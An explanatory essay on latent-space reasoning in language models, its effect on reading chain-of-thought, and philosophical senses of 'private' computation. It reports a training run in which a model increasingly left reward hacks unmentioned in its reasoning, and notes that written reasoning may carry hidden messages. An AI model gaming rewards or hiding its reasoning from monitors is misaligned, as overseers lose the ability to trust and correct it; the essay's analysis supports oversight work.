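# Is latent-space iteration in language models private, unobserved computation?

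## What happens when a language model iterates in latent space?

In latent-space iteration, a language model repeats part of its computation on internal vectors without writing any words between repetitions. Most language models that solve hard problems do their long reasoning in text, writing out intermediate steps that a person can read along with the answer. Several research groups have built models that move some of those steps into the vectors. This affects oversight because developers check what a model is doing partly by reading its written reasoning. In the Google DeepMind paper *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count such reading among the important safety measures for today's models. How much a reader loses when steps are no longer written out depends on how the model is built.

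### From text to vectors and back

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer, which passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier positions in the text into each position, and a small network then transforms the result. The vector at a position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

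At the top of the stack sits the output layer, a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the last hidden state hₜ by W gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(next token) = softmax(W hₜ)

In a step called decoding, the program picks one token from this distribution, usually by a weighted random draw, and writes it out. It then looks up the token's vector in the embedding table and feeds that vector in at the bottom of the stack, and the cycle starts again.

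Information from the hidden states remains available after the model produces a token. At each position, every layer computes a "key", which determines how strongly later positions attend to that position, and a "value", which is what they receive. The program stores both in an attention cache to avoid recomputing them. Later positions can therefore draw on earlier internal work, but only within the same layer, so layer 10 at a new position reads what layer 10 stored at earlier ones. Information passes from earlier positions to later ones and from shallow layers to deep ones. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, point out that in a standard transformer the decoded token is the only route from the deep layers back to the shallow ones.

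Chain of thought, in which a model writes its reasoning before its answer, uses that route. When a model writes "12 × 3 = 36", the 36 becomes input to its bottom layer, and the next pass can build on it. Without the written step, the model has to do all the computation in one pass through its layers. Ge and Liao (2026) observe in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* that a transformer uses the same number of layers for every problem, whether it is "2+2" or a maze of 30 by 30 cells.

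### Feeding the last hidden state back in

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed the detour through the vocabulary. Their method, Coconut (short for Chain of Continuous Thought), gives the model a latent mode in which the program skips the output layer and the random draw. It takes the last hidden state, after the usual final normalization, and uses it directly as the next input. If a marker that opens latent mode stands at position i, the sequence of inputs at a later latent position t is:

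Eₜ = ( e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, …, hₜ₋₁ )

Here e(x) is the embedding of token x, and each h is a continuous thought. A second marker ends latent mode, and the model then writes tokens as before, with the thoughts still in the sequence ahead of the answer. The experimenters place the opening marker right after the question. To decide when to end latent mode, they tried a small classifier and a fixed number of thoughts. Both worked about equally well, so they mostly used the fixed number.

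An ordinary model has never received its own top-layer vectors as input, so it needs training to use them. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, in stages on problems with written solutions. The model first learned to write the solutions in full. At stage k, they replaced the first k written steps with k × c continuous thoughts, where c is a fixed number of thoughts per step. They computed the training error only on the remaining text. Because nothing is randomly sampled between thoughts, gradients can flow from that text back through the whole chain and adjust how the model forms each thought.

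This procedure doesn't require a thought to encode the sentence it replaced. Hao and colleagues say that the objective favours whatever helps predict the later reasoning, and they count this as an advantage because the model may find a better representation than the human wording.

CODI, which Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, developed, keeps the feedback loop and adds a small two-layer network that reshapes each hidden state before it re-enters the model. It drops the staged training. Instead, one set of weights learns two tasks at once. As "teacher", the model learns to write out the full solution. As "student", it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. The total loss is a weighted sum:

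L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD

The first two terms are ordinary word-prediction errors. The third penalizes differences between the student's and teacher's hidden states, across all layers, at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:". Shen and colleagues chose the colon because the hidden state there reflects the effect of all the written steps before it. So the student learns to reproduce the effect of the reasoning just before the answer, but again doesn't have to preserve the wording.

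SIM-CoT is the exception. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, build the chain in the same way:

zₖ = H(Uₖ₋₁),  Uₖ = Uₖ₋₁ ⊕ zₖ

At each latent step k, the model appends its last hidden state at the final position, zₖ, to the sequence. Wei and colleagues add a second network to Coconut and CODI during training. This network receives only zₖ and has to write out the k-th step of the solution in words. Its errors are propagated back into zₖ, which pushes the model to store the information needed to reconstruct the step in that vector. Wei and colleagues remove the second network after training, so the finished model runs at the same speed as before.

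### Running the same layers again

Developers can also leave the token sequence unchanged and apply more layers to each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) did this with Huginn-3.5B, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Its layers fall into three groups: a prelude P that processes the input tokens, a core block R that runs r times, and a coda C that produces the word probabilities.

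e = P(x)
s₀ = random noise
sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, r
p = C(sᵣ)

The core block receives the embedded text e again on every pass, along with its own previous output. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which improves a solution through repeated small corrections, each of which must use the data again. The model deliberately starts from random noise, which encourages it to reach the same kind of result from any starting point. When the researchers restarted it from different noise, its states followed similar paths.

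The prelude has two layers, the core four and the coda two, so the model stores the weights of only eight layers. With r = 32 passes through the core, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, counting repeats. Geiping and colleagues drew r at random during training, with an average near 32, so that users can choose the number of passes when they run the model. The program can also stop early, once two successive passes give nearly the same word probabilities.

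Looped models since then have used far fewer passes. The Ouro models, from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and loop four times. Loopie has 20 billion parameters and loops twice. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most powerful open-source looped transformer to date. According to the paper, such models had been held back because a developer with N times the training compute usually did better to build a model N times larger than to loop a small one N times. Looping also takes time, because each pass must finish before the next can start.

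The survey *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts these methods by direction. Coconut and its relatives work "horizontally", adding positions to the sequence, while Huginn works "vertically", adding depth at each position. Newer designs don't fit neatly into either category. Tirosh and colleagues trained a model whose input at each position pairs a written token with a vector the model predicted one step earlier. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a related design that feeds the top-layer state back into the input during ordinary decoding. Such a model produces readable text at the normal rate while also passing unwritten information from step to step, so the presence of a written chain of thought does not show that only text passes between steps.

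### What the program writes, keeps and overwrites

| | Decoded into text | Kept in the attention cache | Overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | One token per pass | Keys and values for every layer at every position | Nothing |
| Coconut, CODI, SIM-CoT | Nothing between the two markers, then the answer | Keys and values for every layer at every thought's position | Nothing; each thought joins the sequence |
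| Huginn-3.5B | One token after r passes of the core block | Keys and values for each pass, or for a fixed number of passes | The running state s, on every pass; old cache entries too, if the cache has a fixed size |

By default, the program doesn't decode the hidden states during latent iteration. Coconut keeps the output layer, however, and Hao and colleagues note that anyone can compute softmax(W hₜ) at a latent position to probe it, although the model doesn't use the result.

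A looped model normally stores separate keys and values for each layer and each loop, so its cache grows in proportion to the number of loops, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn also works with a fixed number of cache slots. With 16 slots, the 17th pass overwrites what the first pass stored, the 18th overwrites what the second stored, and so on. A test of conversational quality showed no loss even with four slots. The running state s doesn't last as long, because each pass replaces it and the next token starts from fresh noise. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token from the previous token's final state, which reduced the number of passes by one or two on average and made Huginn more like Coconut.

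Each pass overwrites the previous state to save memory. Geiping and colleagues kept the state from every pass and plotted the sequence to study how the model behaves. They found that some states settle to a fixed point while others circle or drift.

### How much can a vector carry?

Meta's Llama 3.2 1B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. Each token it chooses conveys at most log₂ 128,256 bits, or about 17. At 16 bits per number, a hidden state takes up 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits, roughly 1,900 times as much. The difference is larger in Huginn, where a token from the vocabulary of 65,536 conveys at most 16 bits and a state of 5,280 numbers takes up 84,480 bits at the same precision.

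Both figures are upper limits, and the one for the vector is very loose, so they don't show that a continuous thought carries 1,900 times more information than a word. The vector's figure counts every pattern of bits that the memory could hold, but a trained network only ever produces a small fraction of them. Later layers also respond almost identically to two vectors that differ slightly, so many of the stored digits don't affect anything the model does afterwards. And in Coconut the weights and the question fully determine each thought, so a thought adds no information to the question and only puts what is already there into a form that the next pass can use.

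Failed training runs show that latent states can hold far less information than they have room for. In the first attempt to train Huginn, the hidden states at all positions of a text became practically identical, so the thousands of numbers at each position did not distinguish one token from another. In the second attempt, the network's output stopped depending on the state from the previous pass, and 32 passes predicted text no better than one. Wei and colleagues saw a similar collapse in Coconut. When they raised the number of latent thoughts to five, accuracy on school mathematics fell to 12.5 percent and the thoughts became nearly indistinguishable. When they passed the vectors through the output layer, the results still favoured numbers but had lost almost all the plus and minus signs, without which the numbers were of little use.

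The comparison also leaves out the cache. At every step, a model that writes ordinary text passes many vectors to later positions through the stored keys and values, in addition to its 17 bits of token. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a Redwood Research paper by Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), raises this problem when it considers judging a model's readability purely by how few bits it outputs per step. A pass could emit a single token and leave thousands of bits in the cache for later passes to use. A continuous thought is new mainly because it sends a vector from the top of the stack back to the bottom, and less because of its size.

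### Why developers want it

The most obvious reason to iterate in latent space is speed. Hao and colleagues argue that most tokens in a written solution only make it fluent, yet each takes about as much computation as the few that require planning. CODI replaces the written solution with six latent thoughts and two markers. Shen and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 2.7 times over solutions written as bare equations, and 5.9 times over solutions in full sentences.

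Another reason is that decoding forces a choice. Once the program has drawn a word, the model has to continue from it, and the other candidates are discarded. A vector doesn't have to represent a single choice, and Hao and colleagues report continuous thoughts that keep several possible next steps open. Chen and colleagues add that some content may be impossible to put into words. For this reason, Geiping and colleagues hope that looping will help with spatial and physical reasoning, though they don't present this as a result.

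Looping needs no worked solutions to train on, and it works within a short text window. Geiping and colleagues tested the same Huginn weights on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with prompts that invite written reasoning. The model solved none of the problems with one pass per token and between 35 and 42 percent with 32 passes, depending on how strictly answers had to match the expected format. It wrote out steps in both cases, so the loops in this test supported written reasoning rather than replacing it.

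### Serial depth

All of these designs let a model do more computations in sequence before it writes anything. Researchers measure this with serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computations that must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a serial depth of only three, because a program can add four pairs at once, then two, then one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as the length of the longest path through the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Without the size limit, a huge lookup table would make any function look shallow. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest stretch of that path that doesn't pass through something a person can read, such as a written token. For Google's Gemma 3 models, which are ordinary transformers, they calculate upper bounds of 4,490 for the smallest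 and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps for the largest model.

Latent iteration multiplies these numbers. Sheffield and colleagues put it simply: 1,000 continuous thoughts in a row make a model 1,000 times as deep as a single pass, and looping the whole stack k times makes it k times as deep. They also give a rule of thumb for standard transformers, with the logarithms rounded up:

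depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the size of the hidden state and S the length of the text. For Huginn, the rule gives a depth of about 650 when its eight layers run once and about 10,700 at 32 loops. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, it gives about 800 per pass, or about 5,600 for a Coconut run of six thoughts and the first word of the answer. These figures are rough, but Sheffield and colleagues find depths of up to 17,000 in ordinary open-weight models. A small model that iterates in latent space may well do less unobserved serial computation than a large model that does not.

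The worry is that latent iteration could deepen models quickly. Ordinary models deepen slowly because extra layers are expensive to train, whereas an extra loop or thought adds no weights. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even doubling depth by looping would equal years of ordinary scaling, and they mention press reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, may be a looped transformer. Depth can also grow through the cache. If early passes at a new token can read entries that late passes stored at previous tokens, as they can under Huginn's fixed-size cache, then information flows from deep to shallow without passing through a word. Depth then increases with the length of the text, however few loops each token gets.

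Serial depth limits how much sequential work a model could do unobserved, but doesn't measure how much it actually does. Calculating it also requires deciding what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count written tokens if their meanings come from pretraining on human text, but not a vocabulary that the model invents for itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat continuous thoughts as unreadable when calculating serial depth, but they leave open whether they could be turned back into words by a tool such as the logit lens, which applies the output layer to a hidden state to see which words it makes most likely. If such a tool worked reliably, every continuous thought would interrupt the path of unreadable computation, and Coconut would have no more serial depth than plain GPT-2.

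## What would it mean for a computation to be private?

People who call latent-space iteration private can mean at least five things: that it produces no words, that nobody looks at it, that someone is keeping it from a particular person, that nobody understands it, or that only the model could ever know it. Each claim can be true while the other four are false, as the cases in this table show.

| Sense of "private" | What it claims | A case where only this claim holds |
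|---|---|---|
| Unworded | The computation produces no words | A pocket calculator multiplies two numbers while the engineer who designed it records every step and publishes the record |
| Unwatched | Nobody in fact records the steps or looks at them | A model writes its reasoning in plain English to a file that anyone may open, and nobody does |
| Withheld | Someone denies a particular party access | A company's staff read a model's English reasoning, but its customers see only the answer |
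| Undeciphered | Nobody can yet tell what the steps mean | Egyptian hieroglyphs in 1800: writing on public monuments that scholars copied and studied but could not read |
| Unshareable | Nobody but the subject could know, even in principle | A diarist writes "S" in a calendar on public display, for a sensation that only the diarist can ever know |

Philosophers disagree about whether the diarist's case is possible. If it is, it differs from the hieroglyphs because one person understands the sign, and from the company's case because the diarist isn't refusing to share anything.

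These kinds of privacy also differ in what it would take to end them. A developer can observe unwatched steps by keeping a log and reading it. Outsiders could see withheld steps if the developer allowed it or a law required it. Understanding undeciphered steps would take research, which might not succeed. Nothing could make unshareable steps available to others.

Researchers can have full access to a model's computation without understanding it. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined the internal states of Huginn, the looped model with public weights, as it worked on arithmetic problems and was discouraged from writing out steps. The researchers could read every number at every pass. They applied the logit lens and a similar tool built from the model's own final layers, and found little evidence of structured reasoning, though they did not rule it out.

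### The word "neuralese"

"Neuralese," the informal name for unwritten machine reasoning, tends to blur the distinction between these claims. The term first referred to communication between networks. Envisioning's glossary entry *Neuralese* dates it to 2017 and defines it as the signals that artificial agents develop when trained with rewards for coordinating. UniReps' *Neural Babel* describes a project that tried to translate one such code into natural language. Networks had developed the code for a task in which they had to point out some of the objects in a larger set.

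More recent writers use "neuralese" for what happens inside a single language model. In *Reflections on Neuralese* it means reasoning in latent space instead of in tokens. *What is neuralese?* defines it by how results are carried from one pass of the model to the next. A model has a chain of thought if the results are carried in English, and neuralese if they are carried as vectors (lists of numbers). The vectors that ordinary models send from layer to layer within a pass don't count under this definition. A passage quoted in *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* compares a model without neuralese to a person with short-term memory loss, who has to keep writing notes to remember what is going on.

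The change of meaning removed a useful way to check messages. When one network sends a code to another, an observer can tell whether a message worked by whether the receiver picked the right objects. A model that passes vectors to itself has no separate receiver, so an observer can only check the final answer or examine the model's internals.

*What is neuralese?* also argues that once the loop no longer runs through English, people can't monitor a model's intent and can only watch its behaviour. That conclusion depends on a second premise, that nobody can read the vectors. The essay defends this premise by comparing tools that read hidden states to brain scans that don't work yet. But the premise describes the current state of research, and could become false without any change to the architecture.

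### Wittgenstein's diary

The idea of something that only its subject could know is much older than computers. The best-known attack on it is in remarks 243 to 315 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

Wittgenstein uses "private language" to mean a language whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know, so that nobody else could ever understand it. Talking only to oneself does not make a language private in this sense. In his example, an explorer who watched and listened to people who speak only in monologue could learn to translate their language, and could then predict what they would do, because they announce their decisions to themselves. A secret code is not private in this sense either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Private Language* points out that someone else could in principle decipher any such code, however obscure.

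Wittgenstein tests the idea with the diary. The diarist wants to record each time a certain sensation recurs, using the sign "S". The sign can't have a public definition, because then others could understand it. So the diarist concentrates on the sensation while writing "S", as if pointing to the sensation inwardly. This gives "S" a meaning only if it makes the diarist remember the connection correctly later. But nothing distinguishes remembering it correctly from seeming to. In Wittgenstein's words, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and then there is no point in talking about "right". Consulting another memory doesn't help. He compares that to buying several copies of the same morning paper to check that its report is true.

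Many commentators have taken this as an argument about bad memory, because the diarist may later apply "S" to the wrong sensation and never find out. Critics answered that memory is no more reliable for people who use public words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides misread the remark, as the philosopher Anthony Kenny first showed. The diarist has to remember what "S" means, which is different from applying it without error. Suppose the diarist has a sensation now and judges "this is S". If the present sensation is also what gives "S" its meaning, the judgment can't be false, so it doesn't report a fact. On this reading, a language that nobody else could understand would be unintelligible to its own speaker too. The encyclopedia adds that every reading of these remarks is controversial, including its own. Some philosophers think Wittgenstein wanted to show that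 a private language is impossible, and others that the phrase never had a clear sense.

Wittgenstein then gives "S" a public use. The diarist discovers that an instrument shows a rise in blood pressure whenever the sensation occurs, and so can tell from the sensation alone that the pressure is rising. It no longer matters whether the diarist has recognized the "same" sensation each time, so long as the pressure does rise.

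Wittgenstein makes a similar point with his best-known image, in which everyone has a box with something in it called a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and people say they know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes could all contain different things, their contents could keep changing, or some could be empty. If the word "beetle" still has a use among these people, it can't be to name what is in the box, because the contents make no difference to how anyone uses the word. Wittgenstein is rejecting the idea that a word for a sensation works by labelling an inner object, though he says he isn't denying that people have sensations.

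*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) applies Wittgenstein's beetle-in-a-box analogy to artificial agents that develop a signalling system because their training rewards success at a task. Each agent's internal representation is the beetle, and the messages it leads to are consistent and can be decoded. The analogy holds between agents, since none can see another's vectors, but not for the experimenter, who can inspect all of them.

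### Knowing one's own states better than others do

A person might know their own states better than anyone else does, even if others could know them too. Philosophers call this privileged access. *Varieties of Privileged Access* (Alston, 1971) defines it as a position for knowing one's own current mental states that is favourable in a way no one else's is. For example, a friend can know that you feel elated, but you know it in some better way.

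Wittgenstein would object even to this. He thinks that because it makes no sense for me to doubt that I am in pain, it also makes no sense to say "I know I am in pain", except perhaps as a joke. Alston replies that another person can wonder whether Alston feels elated, and that Alston can normally answer that question. It is hard to see how he could unless he knows something the other person does not.

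Alston then asks what the advantage consists in. To know something, on the analysis he uses, a person must believe it, the belief must be justified, and it must be true. He distinguishes six kinds of advantage by how these conditions hang together when the belief is about one's own present state:

- Infallibility: the belief cannot be false.
- Omniscience: a person cannot be in the state without knowing it.
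- Indubitability: nobody can have grounds for doubting that the person knows.
- Incorrigibility: nobody else can show that the belief is false.
- Truth-sufficiency: if the person is in the state, believing so is automatically justified.
- Self-warrant: the belief is automatically justified, even though it may be false.

Alston considers self-warrant the easiest to defend. His counterexample to infallibility, omniscience, indubitability and incorrigibility is a mother who keeps her daughter at home so that the daughter won't grow into a rival, but who sincerely says she only wants to protect her. The mother has a desire she doesn't know about and credits herself with a motive she doesn't have, at least not to the extent she supposes. Other people have good reason to doubt her account and might be able to show that it is wrong. Alston thinks such cases count more clearly against special authority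 over beliefs and desires than against authority over sensations and passing thoughts.

"Cannot" is also ambiguous. It could mean that error is ruled out by logic, by standards of justification, or by those standards together with psychological laws. Weaker versions drop the "cannot" and claim only that a belief of this kind is in fact never mistaken, or rarely mistaken, or not mistaken under normal conditions. Alston combines these distinctions to get 34 varieties of privileged access. He complains that critics usually refute one variety, typically infallibility, and think they have refuted them all.

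Of these claims, the one that experiments on language models can test most directly is that a subject is usually right about its own states. It isn't obvious that a model is more accurate about its states than an outside observer. An observer with a copy of one of Huginn's states has all 5,280 numbers exactly, whereas the model was never trained to report them.

Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, adds a difficulty from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. A subject who wants to keep or communicate a momentary insight has to hold it in memory, and by then the moment has passed. Whether or not this argument holds for people, it applies to a model that describes its own hidden state, because the model writes the description in later passes, using only the information still available to them.

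### Is a hidden state a public fact?

If "private" means that only the subject could know, there is a simple argument that no hidden state is private. A hidden state is a list of numbers in a chip's memory, and anyone with the right access can copy it without changing it. They can even pause the program to do so. Shanahan notes that a language model's computation can stop for any length of time, between tokens or within one, without affecting the result, while a living brain can't be paused. Two people can copy the same state and compare their copies, so there is an independent check on what the state was, which the diarist lacked.

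The best reply is that all this is true, but what matters is what the numbers mean. An overseer wants to know, for example, whether a state stands for a subtotal or for a plan to mislead the user. With a suitable key, someone could interpret the same 5,280 numbers as a step in a sum or as a position in chess. Wittgenstein imagines two people yelling and stamping their feet in a way that a set of rules would translate into a game of chess, and he asks what right anyone would have to say that they were playing a game. His point is that interpretations alone don't determine meaning, because each one needs interpreting in turn. A complete copy of the states would therefore not settle what they mean, and their content might be private even though the numbers are public.

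This shows that someone can have access to the numbers without understanding them, but it doesn't show that the model knows something about their content that nobody else could. If the numbers don't determine what they mean for an outside reader, they don't for the model either, since it has only those numbers, its weights and its other stored vectors to work with. On Saul Kripke's influential 1982 reading of Wittgenstein, the puzzle threatens all meaning, public as well as private, so it would affect hidden states no more than written words.

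Wittgenstein himself resolves the problem by appealing to regular use. A signpost points somewhere because people have a custom of following signposts. Hidden states have something like a use, because certain inputs produce them and they affect later passes in certain ways. Researchers can study both, and can replace one state with another to see what changes. So the content of a hidden state is not private, even if no one has deciphered it.

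There may also be nothing to decipher. Wittgenstein imagines people who seem to speak as they go about ordinary activities, but whose sounds have no regular connection with what they do. Still, if someone gags one of them, that person's actions fall into confusion. Wittgenstein concludes that there isn't enough regularity to call the sounds language. A model's latent steps could likewise be necessary for the right answer without having any content that anyone could translate.

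One could also object that copying the numbers leaves out what it is like, if it is like anything, to be the model. Shanahan thinks this objection rests on a mistake. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he draws on the remarks about private language to argue that words such as "conscious" get their meaning only from what is public, which for him includes brains as well as behaviour. His example is the octopus, which the British Parliament recognized as sentient in 2022 after a report found that it met seven of eight behavioural and neurological criteria. People changed their minds because of evidence that anyone could examine, without having to enter an octopus's mind. By the same reasoning, the mechanisms inside a language model would count as public evidence.

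Shanahan also considers a being whose behaviour is as complex as that of a whole human society and completely inscrutable to us. He argues that the concept of consciousness doesn't apply to such a being, so we shouldn't say that it might be conscious for all we know. Thomas Nagel and David Chalmers, whom he is arguing against, would not accept this. Nagel holds that there are facts about experience that no human language can express, and Chalmers that complete physical knowledge of a creature would still leave us uncertain whether it is conscious. But even if they are right, it is the experience that is hidden from an observer. Other people can still copy the computation, because it is a series of numbers.

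### Who can get the states?

It is little help to users that a computation can be observed in principle if they don't have access to it. Someone who uses a model hosted on the developer's servers sends text and receives text. The hidden states stay on the servers, and so does some of the text. As Shanahan mentions, a conversation with a commercial chatbot begins with a prompt that the user doesn't see. If the developer also withholds the written reasoning, a switch from written to latent steps affects the user only indirectly, by removing the protection of having someone else able to read the reasoning.

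Users can't easily tell how much latent computation there is, either. When reports about the design of GPT-6 Astra first appeared, OpenAI employees said that the model doesn't take many steps before it writes something readable. *What is neuralese?* observes that outsiders had no direct evidence for that claim.

The developer is best placed to observe a computation, since it controls both the weights and the machines. Its engineers can set up the software to save any hidden state while the program runs. But a developer that doesn't save and examine these states knows no more about a particular computation than its customers do.

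An outside auditor gets whatever access the developer agrees to or the law requires. That might be the same text that customers see, a chance to run tests on hidden states at the company's offices, or the weights themselves. An auditor can learn some useful facts with even less access. Redwood Research proposes that companies work with outside evaluators on reports about the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes they never release. Evaluators wouldn't have to see the architecture. Interviews with employees could be enough, if employees also had a way to report false statements. An auditor would then know roughly how much a model could compute between readable points, but not what it computed on any occasion.

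Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders inspect computation that usually only its developer can see. Geiping and colleagues published Huginn's weights, training data, code and some intermediate versions. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and save every state without its creators learning that the run took place. Access to those states therefore depends on who controls the computer running the model.

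### Replay

A state that nobody saved may still be recoverable. A language model is a series of fixed arithmetic operations, so running it again with the same weights, input and any random numbers it used gives the same states. Programs normally generate random numbers from a seed, a short starting value that determines the whole sequence, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the numbers.

To replay a run of Huginn, an investigator needs the weights, the full input text (including any instructions the user didn't see), and the settings, such as the number of passes and the size of the attention cache. The run also uses random numbers to generate the noise that each token starts from and to pick each word. If a transcript exists, the investigator can feed in the recorded words instead of drawing new ones, so the only random seed needed is the one for the noise. Replaying Coconut's continuous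 thoughts requires only the weights, the question and the number of thoughts, because they involve no randomness.

A developer that keeps its transcripts and seeds can therefore decide later which computations to examine, unless it deletes or loses the version of the model that produced them. Customers of a hosted model can't replay the computations because they don't have the weights.

In practice, a replay often isn't exact. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn mostly in bfloat16, a format that keeps only about eight binary digits of precision. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the program adds the two ones first, it gets 256 + 2 = 258.

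Each layer adds up thousands of products, and the order can change with the type of chip, the version of the software and the number of other users' requests the chip is handling at the same time. Chips usually keep extra digits while they add, which reduces the rounding differences but doesn't remove them. The same seed can therefore give slightly different states on a different machine.

Decoding into words hides most of these differences. Two runs whose scores differ in the last digit will nearly always pick the same word, so the next pass starts from exactly the same embedding, although the stored keys and values still differ slightly. Occasionally two words are almost tied, the runs pick different ones, and the texts diverge from there. An investigator with a transcript can prevent this by supplying the word that the original run chose.

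No such correction takes place between continuous thoughts, so a small error in one goes straight into the next, where it may shrink or grow. The only way to find out which happens in a given case is to replay the model many times. Small errors probably matter little in Huginn, since its states follow similar paths even from different starting noise, which is a much bigger disturbance than rounding. For the same reason, an investigator who had lost the seed could still get a rough idea of what happened. But when Huginn runs with early stopping, a token close to the stopping threshold might take one pass more or fewer on the second run.

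An approximate replay is enough to find out what kind of computation a model carried out, but it can't prove that a disputed state had exactly the values someone claims. To prove that, the developer has to save the states when they occur.

### What a record costs

Each of Huginn's states contains 5,280 numbers and takes up 10,560 bytes at two bytes per number. Recording the states from 32 passes takes 10,560 × 32 = 337,920 bytes, or about 338 kilobytes, for each token, compared with two bytes for the token itself.

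| What the developer saves | Per token | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The token only | 2 bytes | 2 kB |
| The state after the last pass | 10,560 bytes | 10.6 MB |
| The state after each of 32 passes | 337,920 bytes | 338 MB |
| The output of all 132 layers, counting repeats | 1,393,920 bytes | 1.4 GB |

The full set of 32 states takes up about 169,000 times as much space as the text. For one experiment, a researcher could keep the states for a thousand tokens on any laptop. But a service that handled a billion tokens a day with this model would add 338 terabytes of states to its records daily, compared with two gigabytes of text. Larger models have larger states, though most looped models since Huginn make far fewer passes.

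Coconut's thoughts take much less storage. The smallest GPT-2 has hidden states of 768 numbers, so at two bytes per number, six continuous thoughts for a whole problem take 9,216 bytes, less than one of Huginn's states.

For a looped model, it makes sense to save the text, seeds and weights, and recompute the states when someone wants them. This requires running the model again, but the second run is faster because the program already has the words and can process all positions in the text together instead of waiting for each new word. Continuous thoughts can't be processed together because each depends on the one before, and the same is true of Huginn's states when it starts each token from the previous token's final state. A developer can also save the states for a small random sample of conversations, or have a monitor examine them as they occur and save only its result.

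So latent steps can be stored for inspection, at least in a model like Huginn, but someone still has to look at them, as with reasoning in plain English. *What is neuralese?* lists ways a written chain of thought can fail as a safeguard. The text may leave out important information or carry a hidden message. A developer may also decide that a model is safely cut off from the internet and doesn't need monitoring, or its staff may be too busy to pay attention to the monitors they have. The essay says this last failure appears to have occurred in the 2026 incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI company Hugging Face.

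## How much do frontier models already compute without writing it down?

Even without continuous thoughts or looped layers, a language model computes in hidden states before it writes each word. It can answer 17 × 3, for example, without writing down any intermediate steps. How hard a problem a model can solve this way matters for oversight, and that limit rose sharply for the strongest models in 2026.

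### What written reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought is text that the model generates word by word, just as it generates the answer, rather than a log of the computation, and it may leave out things that affected the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) still recommended that developers monitor written reasoning and consider how their decisions affect it. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

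"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" gives two reasons to expect written reasoning to be informative. On hard problems, a model has to write because it needs the text as working memory. On easier problems, it may write anyway because training has made it tend to. The paper calls the opportunity to monitor models this way fragile because further training or a new architecture could weaken either reason.

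Experiments with hints help separate the two. A researcher adds a clue to a question, then checks whether the answer changes and whether the written reasoning mentions the clue. Dhoot tested eleven models and found that they readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones. When a hint took real computation to use, the models wrote that computation out. So a reader can count on seeing only the steps that a model can't do without writing. As models become able to do more within their layers, they need to write down less of their reasoning.

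Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety card for its model Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning, and looked for reward hacks, which are solutions that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end.

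Over the same run, solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common, while words about hacking became 61 percent less common. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the thoughts, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that pressure on the text caused the drop. One small experiment can't show how often Gemini models in public use leave such things out, but it does show that a model can do more of something while writing less about it.

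### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) traces the claim to an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development, who identified the technique as recurrent depth, in which the model uses the same layers repeatedly before each token. The Information added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, but people inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried that developers might take the technique much further.

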